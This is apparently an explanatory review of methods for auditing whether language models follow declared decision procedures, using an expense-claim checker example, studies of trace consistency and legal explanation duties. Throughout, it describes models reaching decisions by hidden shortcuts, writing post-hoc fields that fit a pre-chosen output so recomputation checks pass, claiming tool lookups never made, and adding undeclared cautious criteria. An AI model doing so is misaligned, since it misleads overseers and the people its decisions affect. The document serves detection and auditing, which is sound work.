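# Auditing whether a model followed its declared decision procedure

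## What a declared procedure is, and what it means to follow it

A declared decision procedure is a stated rule or set of steps for reaching a decision. Organisations that use large language models to grade answers or screen applications often supply one as a checklist, a scoring rubric, a set of weights or a written policy. They ask the model to fill in the intermediate entries before giving its decision. The written record of those steps is a *trace*, and each named entry in it, such as a checklist answer or a sub-score, is a *field*. Auditing the model means finding out whether the procedure produced the decision, or whether the model reached it some other way and the trace merely fits it.

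Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) call this way of working "schema-guided reasoning" in *Breaking the Chain*. Practitioners like it because it appears to give them control. A doctor who corrects one item on a diagnostic checklist, or a teacher who changes one rubric score, expects the final decision to change accordingly.

### An expense-claim checker

Suppose a company uses a model to check employees' expense claims. For each claim, the model receives the claim form, the supporting documents and the company's instructions. It must fill in four yes/no fields: receipt attached, filed within 30 days, under the limit, and manager approved. It must then approve the claim if all four are "yes" and reject it otherwise. Of the 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of field values, one requires approval and the other fifteen require rejection. The *decision rule C* is the function that maps the field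 values to the required output.

Suppose an employee submits a $180 hotel bill against a $200 limit, 17 days after the stay, with a scanned receipt and the manager's approval on file. The checker should enter four yeses and output "approve". If it does, its record looks perfect, but how much that record proves depends on how the model came to write it.

### How a model writes a trace and then a decision

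A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. The model produces both the trace and the decision this way, writing the four fields first and then "approve" or "reject".

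*Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) sets this out as a formula. With x for the claim and the instructions, m for the trace and y for the output, it becomes:

p(m, y | x) = p(m | x) · p(y | x, m)

The left side is the probability that the model, given this claim, writes this trace and this decision. On the right, p(m | x) is the probability of the trace given the claim, and p(y | x, m) is the probability of the decision given the claim and the trace. Each is a product of single-token probabilities. The decision term is conditioned on the trace, so the fields can influence the decision. It is also conditioned on the claim, so the hotel's name, the amount and any pleading note from the employee are still in the model's input when it decides.

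For example, suppose the model gives "reject" a probability of 2% when the trace has four yeses, and 60% when it has "manager approved: no". The field affects the decision, but the model would still approve four in ten such claims, and the procedure forbids all of those approvals. Ordinary code that implemented C would never approve them, because its only input would be the four values, not the rest of the claim.

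The claim reaches the decision through *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws, at each position in the text, on the internal states it computed at earlier positions. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that an answer's tokens can attend directly to the instruction as well as to the reasoning, which lets the model bypass the reasoning. Their remedy includes blocking attention from the answer to the instruction while the model writes the answer. Even then, the model can draw on more than the visible words of the trace, because the internal states at the trace's positions were computed with the instruction in view and can carry information from it. In the expense example, the state at the word "yes" after "under the limit" might hold information about the hotel chain. Wang and colleagues count such information as having passed through the reasoning, which is a fair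 description of the architecture, but an auditor who has only the text cannot see it.

Training does not by itself make the trace an accurate account. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to get written reasoning from a model. One is to prompt for it, with worked examples or a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". The other is to train a *reasoning model*, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, which produces a thinking passage without such a prompt. DeepSeek-R1's developers trained it with rewards from a simple function that checks the result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an objective of this kind, which scores the answer, does not require the model's description of itself to be accurate. Models that write out their steps do get more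 questions right, so the text often helps produce the answer, but it can do so without being a true report of how the model reached that answer.

### Who states the procedure

In the expense example, the operator (the company that deploys the model) sets the procedure by choosing the fields and fixing C before the first claim arrives. An auditor can therefore compute the required output for any set of field values. Somov and colleagues study only tasks with this property. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a rubric of weighted true/false items, and the grade is the sum of the item scores.

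A model can also state its own procedure. When choosing a supplier, it might announce that price will count for 50% of the score, delivery time for 30% and reputation for 20%, then score each candidate and name a winner. Or it might just reason in prose. The auditor must then recover the rule from the model's text, and a phrase like "on balance" may leave no definite rule to recover. Unlike with the company's fixed checklist, the model may also have already settled on a supplier and then produced weights that favour it, in which case correct arithmetic will still yield that supplier. Researchers call reasoning that a model writes to support an answer it has already settled on *post-hoc reasoning*.

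A checker that ignores the company's four fields has disobeyed an instruction. When a model declares weights it devised itself and then ignores them, it has given a false account of how it decided, even though nobody told it to use those weights.

### The declared path and the shortcut

Let X be the input (the claim, its documents and the instructions), M the trace and Y the output. On the declared path, from X to M to Y, the claim determines the fields and the fields determine the decision. A *shortcut* goes directly from X to Y.

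Wang and colleagues define faithful reasoning in the *CASE* paper as the case in which the instruction affects the answer only through the written reasoning. In the letters used here,

p(y | x, m) = p(y | m).

The equation means that once you know the four field values, further facts about the claim don't help predict the decision. This rules out the shortcut, but it is too weak for a declared procedure. A checker that approved any claim with at least three yeses would satisfy the equation and break the company's rule. The procedure requires y to equal C(m) for every claim and every combination of field values, which implies the equation. This is hard to check from a file of ordinary decisions, because the file contains only the pairings of claim and fields that the model itself produced, and in those the claim and the fields nearly always support the same decision.

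*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) describes four causal structures that can link a model's instruction, its chain of thought (CoT, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer), and the answer itself. The ideal is a causal chain, in which the reasoning alone determines the answer. In a "common cause" structure, the instruction produces both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. This is hard to spot from the response unless the two visibly conflict. In isolation, the extreme case, neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer. In "full connection", the instruction affects the answer both directly and through the reasoning. Models that write from left to right generally have this last structure, so the expense checker's answer usually depends on both its declared procedure and a shortcut around it, and an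 auditor wants to know how much each contributes.

Reasoning models produce a thinking passage before their explicit reasoning, and *Correlation or Causation* (2025) treats that passage as a separate, fourth variable. An expense checker built on such a model might work through the whole claim and reach a verdict in its thinking passage before filling in the four fields. The fields would then appear before the decision in the written answer, even though the model had filled them in after deciding.

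### Five claims an auditor might make

An auditor who signs off on the hotel claim could be asserting any of the following:

1. The trace is well formed.
2. Its fields are true.
3. The output agrees with the fields.
4. The recorded actions took place.
5. The fields caused the output.

A well-formed trace has all four fields, a permitted value in each, and a decision at the end. Software can check this, but the check doesn't establish that the values are true. If the employee had filed on day 41 and the checker had entered "yes" under "filed within 30 days", the trace would still be well formed, and someone would have to look at the dates to find the error.

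A checker can fill in every field correctly and still give the wrong output. Suppose the manager never approved the bill. The checker correctly enters "no" in the field for the manager's approval and "yes" in the other three, but then approves the claim, which C forbids. *Consistency* means that the output matches C's result for the fields as written. An auditor can check it by recomputing C, without opening the claim.

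Next, suppose the company instructs the checker to look up the manager's approval in the finance system, and the trace records that lookup. The manager did approve, all four fields are true, and the output is consistent with them. But the finance system's log contains no query. The checker entered "yes" because nearly every claim it handles has approval, so its entry will be wrong on the next unapproved claim. Auditors can find evidence of this failure only in records that the model does not write. *Conformance* is agreement between the actions in such records and the declared workflow.

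Finally, even if the query appears in the log, the fields are true and the output agrees with them, the checker may still be approving every bill under $200 from a familiar hotel chain. It would then have approved this bill even if the manager's field had been "no". The declared path and the shortcut lead to the same decision on this claim, so an auditor can't tell from the record which one the checker followed. Somov and colleagues likewise note that a model can achieve consistency through a shortcut from the input that happens to agree with the trace. For more evidence, an auditor can change a field while holding the claim fixed and see whether the decision changes (an *edit test*), compare many decisions, or read the model's internal activations with a small classifier (a *probe*).

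The items on the list are not cumulative. A checker might misread the filing date, enter "no", and reject the claim because of that "no". The field is false and the decision is wrong, but the fields caused the output as the procedure prescribes. The company should fix the date reading and leave the decision step alone. Auditors who report only that "the model got it wrong" omit which step needs fixing.

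Any simple definition of faithfulness has trouble with a model that works out all four facts internally, combines them internally by rule C, and then writes down both the facts and the result. The company's criteria decided the claim, but the written fields did not, so a manager who corrected one of them would see no change in the output. The trace is faithful as a description of the grounds for the decision, but not as a control that people can use to steer it. *Faithfulness* generally means that the trace describes what caused the output, while in edit tests it means that the output depends on the written trace as the procedure says it should. An employee who wants to know why the company refused a claim needs the first sense to hold, and a manager who wants to override the checker by editing its fields needs the second.

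### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, a distinction most later work relies on. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge will act on it.

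Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend stricter evaluation than is common. They argue that people should not judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because a reader who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Such readers measure plausibility instead. Showing that people work better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their results would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

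They also warn against trusting a method because its design seems transparent. They argue that "inherent interpretability" is a claim that needs the same testing as any other. A four-field checklist is easy to trust in this way because it is short and orderly and looks like the workings of the decision.

Whether the answer is correct is a separate question from whether the explanation is faithful or plausible. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu, who cautions against confusing a faithful explanation with one that gives the right argument for the task. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful. The expense checker that approves the hotel bill because of the chain's name is correct and plausible but unfaithful. The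 expense checker that misreads the date and rejects the expense as a result is faithful but incorrect, and it is plausible until somebody checks the date.

Some researchers doubt that written reasoning can be faithful at all. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, spreads its computation over many components working at once, so a single sequential narrative captures at most one of many causal pathways. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) argues the same and calls the written chain a "lossy projection" of the model's internal states. This is a persuasive objection to reading a trace as a transcript of the computation, but it has less force against a declared procedure, which makes a narrower claim. The company's checklist implies only that the decision depends on four values through C. That can be exactly true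 however many components share the work, just as a pocket calculator can be adding whatever the layout of its circuits. Parallel pathways are still a reason to expect shortcuts, because, according to the survey, models often use memorised material, rules of thumb and proper algorithms on the same problem at the same time.

Jacovi and Goldberg had already conceded that any explanation loses information, and they called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They proposed measuring faithfulness by degree, which may vary across models, tasks and regions of the input. This approach can work for the expense checker. Its output might follow the fields on almost all routine claims but not on large bills from senior staff, and a company would want to know about both.

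### Two legal duties

The difference between a stated procedure and the one that ran also matters in law. In Case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data-protection law, entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the party responsible for the data must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data were used in the decision and how, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over an algorithm does not meet this duty, and the data-protection site datenschutz-notizen reports that, under the judgment, a detailed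 description of every step does not either. The Court suggested telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

The American duty is narrower. A lender that turns down an application must give or offer specific reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against lending discrimination. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but must disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. The comment gives the age of a car as an example. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the rule puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. Under the Federal Reserve's parallel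 regulation, in a copy that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, ticking a reason on the sample form does not satisfy the duty if the listed reasons are not the factors the lender actually used.

The American rule has stayed in place while related guidance and other parts of the regulation changed. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on denial notices, one of them about credit decisions based on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The regulation and its official interpretation do not depend on those circulars, which were guidance. In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office. The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes changes to disparate-impact liability, the ban on discouraging applicants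 and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to denial notices. A separate rule of May 2026 dropped "denial-reason data" from the statistics that lenders report on small-business loans, not from the notices sent to applicants. The comment on factors "actually considered or scored" was still on the bureau's site in August 2026. On 29 October two organisations sued over the bureau's cuts to Regulation B. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, describes a challenge to the removal or narrowing of three protections.

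## Checks that read only the trace

The easiest audit of the expense checker uses only its saved records and the company's rule, so the auditor doesn't need the claims, the logs or access to the model. For every decision the checker has made, code can test whether the record is well formed and whether its output agrees with its fields.

### Enforcing a format

A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the record a model must produce. The expense checker's schema would specify four fields, each limited to "yes" or "no", and a final decision limited to "approve" or "reject". The record is usually in JSON, a common text format for named values. Developers can make the model follow the schema as it writes, or check the record afterwards.

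*Constrained decoding* acts while the model writes. Before picking each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record. It masks the rest by setting their probability to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the receipt is a blurred scan, and the model gives "unclear" a probability of 50%, "yes" 30% and "no" 20%. The schema forbids "unclear", so the software removes it, and the model writes "yes" with probability 0.3/0.5 = 60%. The record is valid, but it doesn't show that the model was in doubt.

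The other method lets the model finish, validates the result, and asks again if it fails. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, used it with five models that had to write logical proofs as structured records. Each record listed a series of claims, the premises or earlier claims that supported each one, and a verdict. The software checked that the required fields were present, that every cited support existed, and that no chain of support was circular. If a record was malformed, the model got one more prompt, which contained the parser's error message. After this retry, only 2 of 4,085 runs still had an invalid record. An auditor should also ask for the failed attempts, because a retry produces a new response, whose decision may differ from the first.

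Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much a valid format contributes to a correct result on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model must call a software function with the right arguments. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, enforcing a schema raised the share of well-formed calls from 0.845 to 1.000, but the share with the right function and arguments rose only from 0.520 to 0.575. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and the schema did not change their accuracy. Verma thinks Qwen's small gain probably came from calls that had been right in substance but malformed, although the published figures do not track individual calls. Mistral-7B, despite its perfect format, still called a function in more than half of the cases where none applied.

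Validators also introduce errors. A fourth model in Verma's test wrote its calls in a format that the parser couldn't read. The parser counted most of the model's output as invalid and treated the unread calls as decisions not to call anything, which gave the model a near-perfect score for restraint. Verma left the model out of the comparison.

A schema also fixes the order in which the model writes the fields. A model writes from left to right, so a decision field that comes before the reasoning field cannot depend on the reasoning in it. If the company's schema put the decision first, the checker would write "approve" and then fill in the four fields with that decision already in its context. Every record would still pass validation. The auditor should check the order in the raw output, because the entries of a JSON object are unordered and software may rearrange them in storage.

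Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had models judge other models' answers to medical and scientific questions. The judge decided whether an answer met a rubric criterion, and wrote a critique either before or after that verdict. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then assessed whether the critique supported the verdict. In seven of eight settings, the critique agreed with the verdict more often when the judge wrote it afterwards. An auditor who chose the more consistent order would therefore usually pick the one in which the written critique could not have influenced the verdict. Giving the verdict first did not make the verdicts worse, and in five of the eight settings it produced the most accurate ones.

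### What a fixed format costs

A demanding format can make a model worse at the task. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave four models 100 problems from MATH-Hard, the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems. Fan compared a short prompt to think step by step with a long prompt that asked for a JSON record of the known values, the approach, each step with a check on it, and the final answer. With the long prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with either prompt.

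The length of the instructions explains only a small part of this. Fan also tried a prose prompt that asked for the same content without the JSON, and Haiku still got 80.7%. Much of Haiku's loss came from hitting its token limit. GPT-4o-mini's loss persisted when Fan quadrupled the limit, so for that model the format seems to interfere with the reasoning.

Verma separated the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by a few points, and two of the three models improved. Enforcing it by masking tokens then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 80.5% to 55.2%. Fan found large losses from a prompt alone, but with a heavy template and hard problems. On GSM8K, Fan also found that JSON changed accuracy by at most four points. A company that wants to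 know how its checklist affects accuracy will have to measure the effect on its own model and its own claims.

Fan's remedy was to let the model reason freely and then copy the result into JSON. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. It is sensible engineering, but an expense checker that worked this way could reach its verdict in prose and then copy it into four fields. The fields would then record a decision the model had already made, so the auditor would need to keep the prose and examine that instead.

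### Training a model to keep to its template

Developers can also train a model to produce an orderly trace, as *ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did with three sizes of Qwen3. The trained models restate the problem, list the facts, write a numbered plan, reason through the solution, give the answer, and then assess their own work. The plan is a procedure the model declares for itself, so ReFIne comes close to the case an auditor cares about.

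The models first imitated several thousand worked examples in this layout. They then practised on 2,000 problems and received a reward with four equally weighted parts: a correct answer, every section tag appearing exactly once and in order, a confidence score that matched the result, and reasoning that referred back to the earlier sections. The program scored the last part by looking for the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan". Each word earned a third of that part, whether or not the model followed the plan.

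Sun and colleagues then measured three things that are easy to run together:

| Measure | What it tests | Before the reward stage | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Every section appears once, in order | not given here | over 99.7% on average |
| Naming the plan | The reasoning contains the plan's tag | 32–56% of traces | 82–99.9% of traces |
| Following the plan | A judge model finds every planned step carried out, in order, with none added | 0.89–0.98 of traces | 0.90–0.97 of traces |

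The ranges cover three model sizes and four benchmarks. The models learned to mention the plan far more often, but the rate at which they were judged to follow it barely changed. That rate was already high, so the reward had little room to raise it. Still, anyone who used mentions of the plan to measure whether models followed it would have reported a huge improvement that the more direct measure does not show.

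The judge, a language model called QwQ-32B, compared one part of the text with another, so its score measures whether the written reasoning matches the written plan. Sun and colleagues argue that the high scores make after-the-fact storytelling less likely. That seems too strong, because a model that already expects a particular solution can write a plan for it and then follow that plan in its written reasoning. Their better evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which corrupting the earlier sections sharply reduced accuracy. That experiment required editing the traces, so a judge that only reads finished traces could not have produced this evidence.

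### Recomputing the output

For a procedure with a fixed rule, an auditor can do without a judge. The program reads the fields, applies C, and compares the result with the output that the model gave. Somov and colleagues call the share of cases in which the two agree *in-distribution faithfulness*, or F_ID:

F_ID = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here N is the number of cases, and mᵢ and yᵢ are the model's trace and output for case i. The bracket equals 1 when C gives the same output as the model and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, F_ID measures consistency.

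Suppose the expense checker has handled 500 claims, with these results:

| Fields as written | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Four yeses (C requires approval) | 425 | 5 |
| At least one no (C requires rejection) | 15 | 55 |

The output agrees with the fields in 425 + 55 = 480 cases, so F_ID = 480/500 = 0.96. But a checker that filled in the same fields and then approved everything, without using them, would still score 430/500 = 0.86. The second row is more informative, because there the checker broke the rule in 15 of 70 cases, or 21%. An auditor should report F_ID separately for each output that C can require, since most of the company's money is at risk in the smaller group.

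Somov and colleagues measured F_ID for 12 open models on four tasks. Scores varied widely even within a task, from 0.28 for Llama-3.2 3B to 0.92 for Qwen-3 4B on chemistry grading, and from 0.13 to 0.87 on fact-checking, where the fields are answers to yes/no sub-questions. The best scores were lower on the other two tasks, at 0.66 when the trace was a query over a table and 0.74 for tracing a short computer program. Even the largest model, Qwen3-235B, scored only 0.45 on fact-checking, though it scored 0.83 on chemistry.

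A low score does not always mean that a model ignored its fields. As Somov and colleagues point out, the model may have tried to apply C and got the sum wrong. The company can remove that problem by having ordinary code compute the decision from the fields. A high score can also mislead, because the output can agree with the fields for unrelated reasons. Somov and colleagues therefore pair F_ID with a stricter measure, F_Strong, which also requires agreement after someone edits the trace.

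### Where a poker player's record breaks down

A record often has more than one place where a step can fail to follow from the one before. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) used a judge model to score, from 0 to 2, how well poker-playing models' actions matched their reasoning. The models scored between 1.53 and 1.87, compared with 2.0 for the professional baseline. A single score like this doesn't show whether a model drew the wrong conclusion from its reasoning or drew the right one and then did something else.

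*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured the two separately. Models played Texas Hold'em in a simulator. On each turn, they wrote four labelled lines giving their equity, their pot odds, the rule, and their decision, and then gave their move in JSON. Equity is roughly the player's chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the amount a player must pay to stay in, divided by the pot after that payment, so a player who must put 10 chips into a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10/60 = 0.167. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call (pay to stay in without raising).

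When there was an explicit decision line to compare against, the model's move conflicted with it in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. This check compares two parts of the model's own output, so confirming that a deployed system then took the action requires the tool logs.

The step from the written inputs to the decision was weaker. In one hand, Haiku wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, since 0.42 is well above 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. Haiku instead decided to call, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents. Its inputs were reasonable and it carried out its decision, so the failure was in applying the rule.

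Wang found misapplications like this in 11.3% of Haiku's fully parsed decisions and 3.1% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. The count includes only moves that also differed from a reference strategy and had a reasonably accurate equity estimate. Fields and output could therefore disagree more often than these figures show, which would put Haiku's F_ID at about 0.89 at most.

Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule. If Haiku had simply had trouble comparing numbers, it would have erred in both directions, so it was apparently adding a preference for caution that the rule did not contain. When Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically and leave out remarks about the quality of the hand, the misapplication rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8% in a fresh comparison. Auditors can usefully look for this kind of one-sided error. If the expense checker's 15 wrongful approvals were all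 for senior staff, the mismatches would suggest an undeclared criterion, and the company would have found it without examining the model's internals.

### Recomputing each step

When a procedure has many steps, an auditor can recompute each step as well as the final output. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each step added, subtracted, multiplied or divided two earlier values. The prompt contained the entire procedure, so the models didn't have to work out a method.

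The checking program judged each step by the values that the model itself had written earlier. Take a procedure that starts with S₁ = 6 and S₂ = 2 and continues:

- S₃ = S₁ + S₂ = 8
- S₄ = S₃ − S₂ = 6
- S₅ = S₄ / S₂ = 3
- S₆ = S₅ × S₃ = 24
- S₇ = S₆ − S₄ = 18

Suppose a model writes S₅ = 4 when the correct value is 3, then writes S₆ = 32 and S₇ = 26. The answer is wrong, but the program finds only one faulty step, because 32 and 26 follow correctly from the mistaken 4. If the model instead writes S₅ = 4, S₆ = 24 and S₇ = 18, it reaches the right answer even though 4 × 8 is not 24. The model seems to have used 3 for S₅ while writing 4, so the text alone is evidence that the trace is unfaithful.

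Panda and colleagues found that seven of the ten models that usually showed their work reached a correct answer despite an incorrect intermediate step in 12–20% of all examples. These cases may not all be like the one above, since an early error may be in a value that no later step uses. Still, checking only final answers would miss many departures from the procedure.

Among those ten models, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 88.8% in 5-step procedures to 28.4% in 95-step ones. Losing track of the procedure also accounted for more of the first errors, with skipped steps and wrong operands rising from 22.5% to 36.3%. A check that only counted steps would have missed many of these failures, because only 36.9% of the outputs with exactly the required number of step labels had every step right.

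The result depends on how strict the checker is. Panda and colleagues allowed an error of 0.1% in each value. When they raised the limit to 1%, the share of steps that the model Magistral-Small completed before its first error rose from 51.7% to 85.1%, because many of its mistakes were small rounding errors. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, often gave its answer without writing the steps, so the checker had nothing to check.

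Canoğlu and Qara did the equivalent for logic. Their software translated each claim in a model's proof, and the supports cited for it, into formal logic and passed them to a theorem prover, a program that searches for a strict derivation. The prover accepted a claim only if it followed from those supports. When a model had answered "uncertain", the software tried to settle the question from the premises and the accepted claims. This corrected 326 verdicts and made 19 correct ones wrong. In many cases, then, the model had written down useful steps but failed to draw the conclusion from them.

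Canoğlu and Qara do not assume that a step the prover accepts faithfully describes the model's internal reasoning. They also do not treat a rejected step as invalid, because the error may be in the translation into logic.

### Checking reasoning in prose

Free-text reasoning has no fields for code to read, and crude substitutes can mislead badly. Wang also tried a parser that searched the poker players' prose for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the conclusion. With this parser, Haiku appeared to contradict its own reasoning in 26.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% when Wang used the labelled decision line. Most of the apparent contradictions were parser errors, because players often mention several moves before choosing one and the parser frequently picked the wrong one.

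A language model can read the prose with more discrimination. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, built a scanner that gives Claude Opus 4.6 a question, some reasoning and an answer, and asks whether the reasoning leads to the answer. It does not ask whether the answer is correct. The scanner looks for six faults:

- The text never engages with the question.
- The reasoning argues in incompatible directions.
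- It is too incoherent to reach a conclusion.
- It reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another.
- It raises a specific consideration that the answer ignores.
- It is too thin to have produced so specific an answer.

Santano tested the scanner on 60 transcripts, many of them altered by hand to contain one of these faults. When the scanner reported an inconsistency, it was right 96% of the time, and it caught 71% of all the inconsistencies. It did much worse on some faults than others, and correctly labelled none of the five transcripts whose reasoning contradicted itself. It also did worse with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the reader, when 73% of its reports were right and it caught 63% of the inconsistencies.

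On transcripts from real safety evaluations, the scanner flagged between 0% and 26% of cases, depending on the model and the task. The highest figure was for Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from. On one question, Gemini's answer, "pretraining", plainly contradicted its reasoning, which had ended by favouring "evaluation". In most of the flagged Gemini cases, however, the reasoning looked too thin, and Google's interface had returned only a summary of it, so the original reasoning may have been adequate. Santano acknowledges this, and also describes consistency as necessary but not sufficient for relying on reasoning traces, since a consistent transcript may still contain post-hoc reasoning.

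### When the rule does not fix an answer

Recomputing an output requires a rule that gives one output for every combination of field values. The expense rule does, but many rubrics list criteria without stating what should happen when they conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one way and uses no more than 12 words. The rubric has a criterion for each of these four merits, so each answer passes two and fails two.

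If the first two criteria are weighted 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. The rubric permits both weightings and everything between them, so it does not support either result.

The general test takes a few lines. Let x list the differences between the two answers, with +1 for each criterion that favours A, −1 for each that favours B, and 0 for a tie. Let W be the set of weightings that the rubric permits. The auditor computes the smallest and the largest value of

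w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

over all weightings w in W, where d is the number of criteria. If even the smallest value is above zero, A wins under every permitted weighting. If even the largest is below zero, B does. Otherwise the rubric leaves the matter open. In the campus example, x = (+1, +1, −1, −1) and the value runs from −0.4 to +0.4.

Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge names a winner in such a case without declaring the premise it added. To measure how often this happens, they gave six open models the exact criterion results for pairs of answers, so the models had nothing to interpret. Under the instructions, a winner had to be better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The models could not use weights or majority votes, and had to return "underdetermined" when the criteria conflicted.

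All six models handled every clear win and every tie correctly. On the 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner anyway in 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of cases. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B to see which choices were stable. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same option after the swap, that option had won on more criteria, although the instructions prohibited majority voting. This is ordinary inconsistency because the rule specified an output for conflicts, and recomputation catches it. On a related test, models with reasoning switched on committed only 2 violations in 9,720 judgments.

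Better reasoning did not help in the same way when the instructions left the trade-off unspecified. GPT-6.1-sol followed the explicit rule without violation on 400 presentations of conflicting answers, but when Pan and colleagues removed the rule, it named a winner in 176 of the same 400. In 119 of those, it never stated the deciding premise. For these verdicts, an auditor should report that the declared procedure was incomplete and that the model filled the gap without recording how. The auditor can't call them inconsistent, because no C exists to compare them with. The company can then supply the missing rule or require the model to declare one before it scores anything.

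Pan and colleagues also used pairs of answers from a set of human ratings, choosing those on which four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. The models had to score the criteria themselves before applying the explicit rule. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid responses, and a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, did so in 35 of 46. Each of these verdicts followed correctly from the model's own scores, which showed one answer winning without a conflict. The models may have read the answers differently from the raters, or they may have preferred one answer and scored the criteria to suit. Recomputing the verdicts from the scores cannot distinguish these explanations, because the verdicts match the scores in both cases.

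### How a shortcut passes

The same thing can happen with the expense checker. Suppose it approves every bill from a familiar hotel chain and rejects every other bill. It can satisfy an auditor who recomputes C just by writing fields that fit the decision. For an approval, it writes four yeses. For a rejection, it can write any of the other fifteen combinations, such as one with a "no" under "receipt attached".

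A model can choose its output by any rule g, so that y = g(x), and then write a trace m for which C(m) = y. Such a trace exists for every output that C can produce. F_ID is then exactly 1, whatever g is. The record also satisfies the schema, and a scanner that reads it will find that the fields lead to the decision. Putting the fields before the decision in the schema doesn't prevent this, because the model may have chosen the output before writing the first field.

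Some of those fields would be false, and an auditor could find them by opening the claims. But opening a claim like the $180 hotel bill would not expose the shortcut, because all four fields are true however the checker decided. A stricter schema or a higher target for F_ID would not expose it either, because the records already meet both.

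## Evidence the model does not write

An auditor can use the finance system's log to check whether the expense checker looked up the manager's approval, because the model cannot adjust that log to suit its decision. Recomputing C does not show whether the lookup happened.

### Claims and calls

A language model only produces text, so it can't query a database by itself. Instead, it writes a request that names a tool and gives the arguments. Software around the model runs the tool and puts the result into the model's input. That software and the systems it reaches are the model's *environment*. A model that works this way over several steps is an *agent*.

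Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write each recorded step as

cᵢ = (nᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, i)

where nᵢ is the tool's name, aᵢ the arguments, rᵢ the result, and i the position in the sequence. The model chooses the name and the arguments, but the tool supplies the result and the environment makes the entry. By contrast, a model can write "I confirmed the approval in the finance system" whether or not it sent a query.

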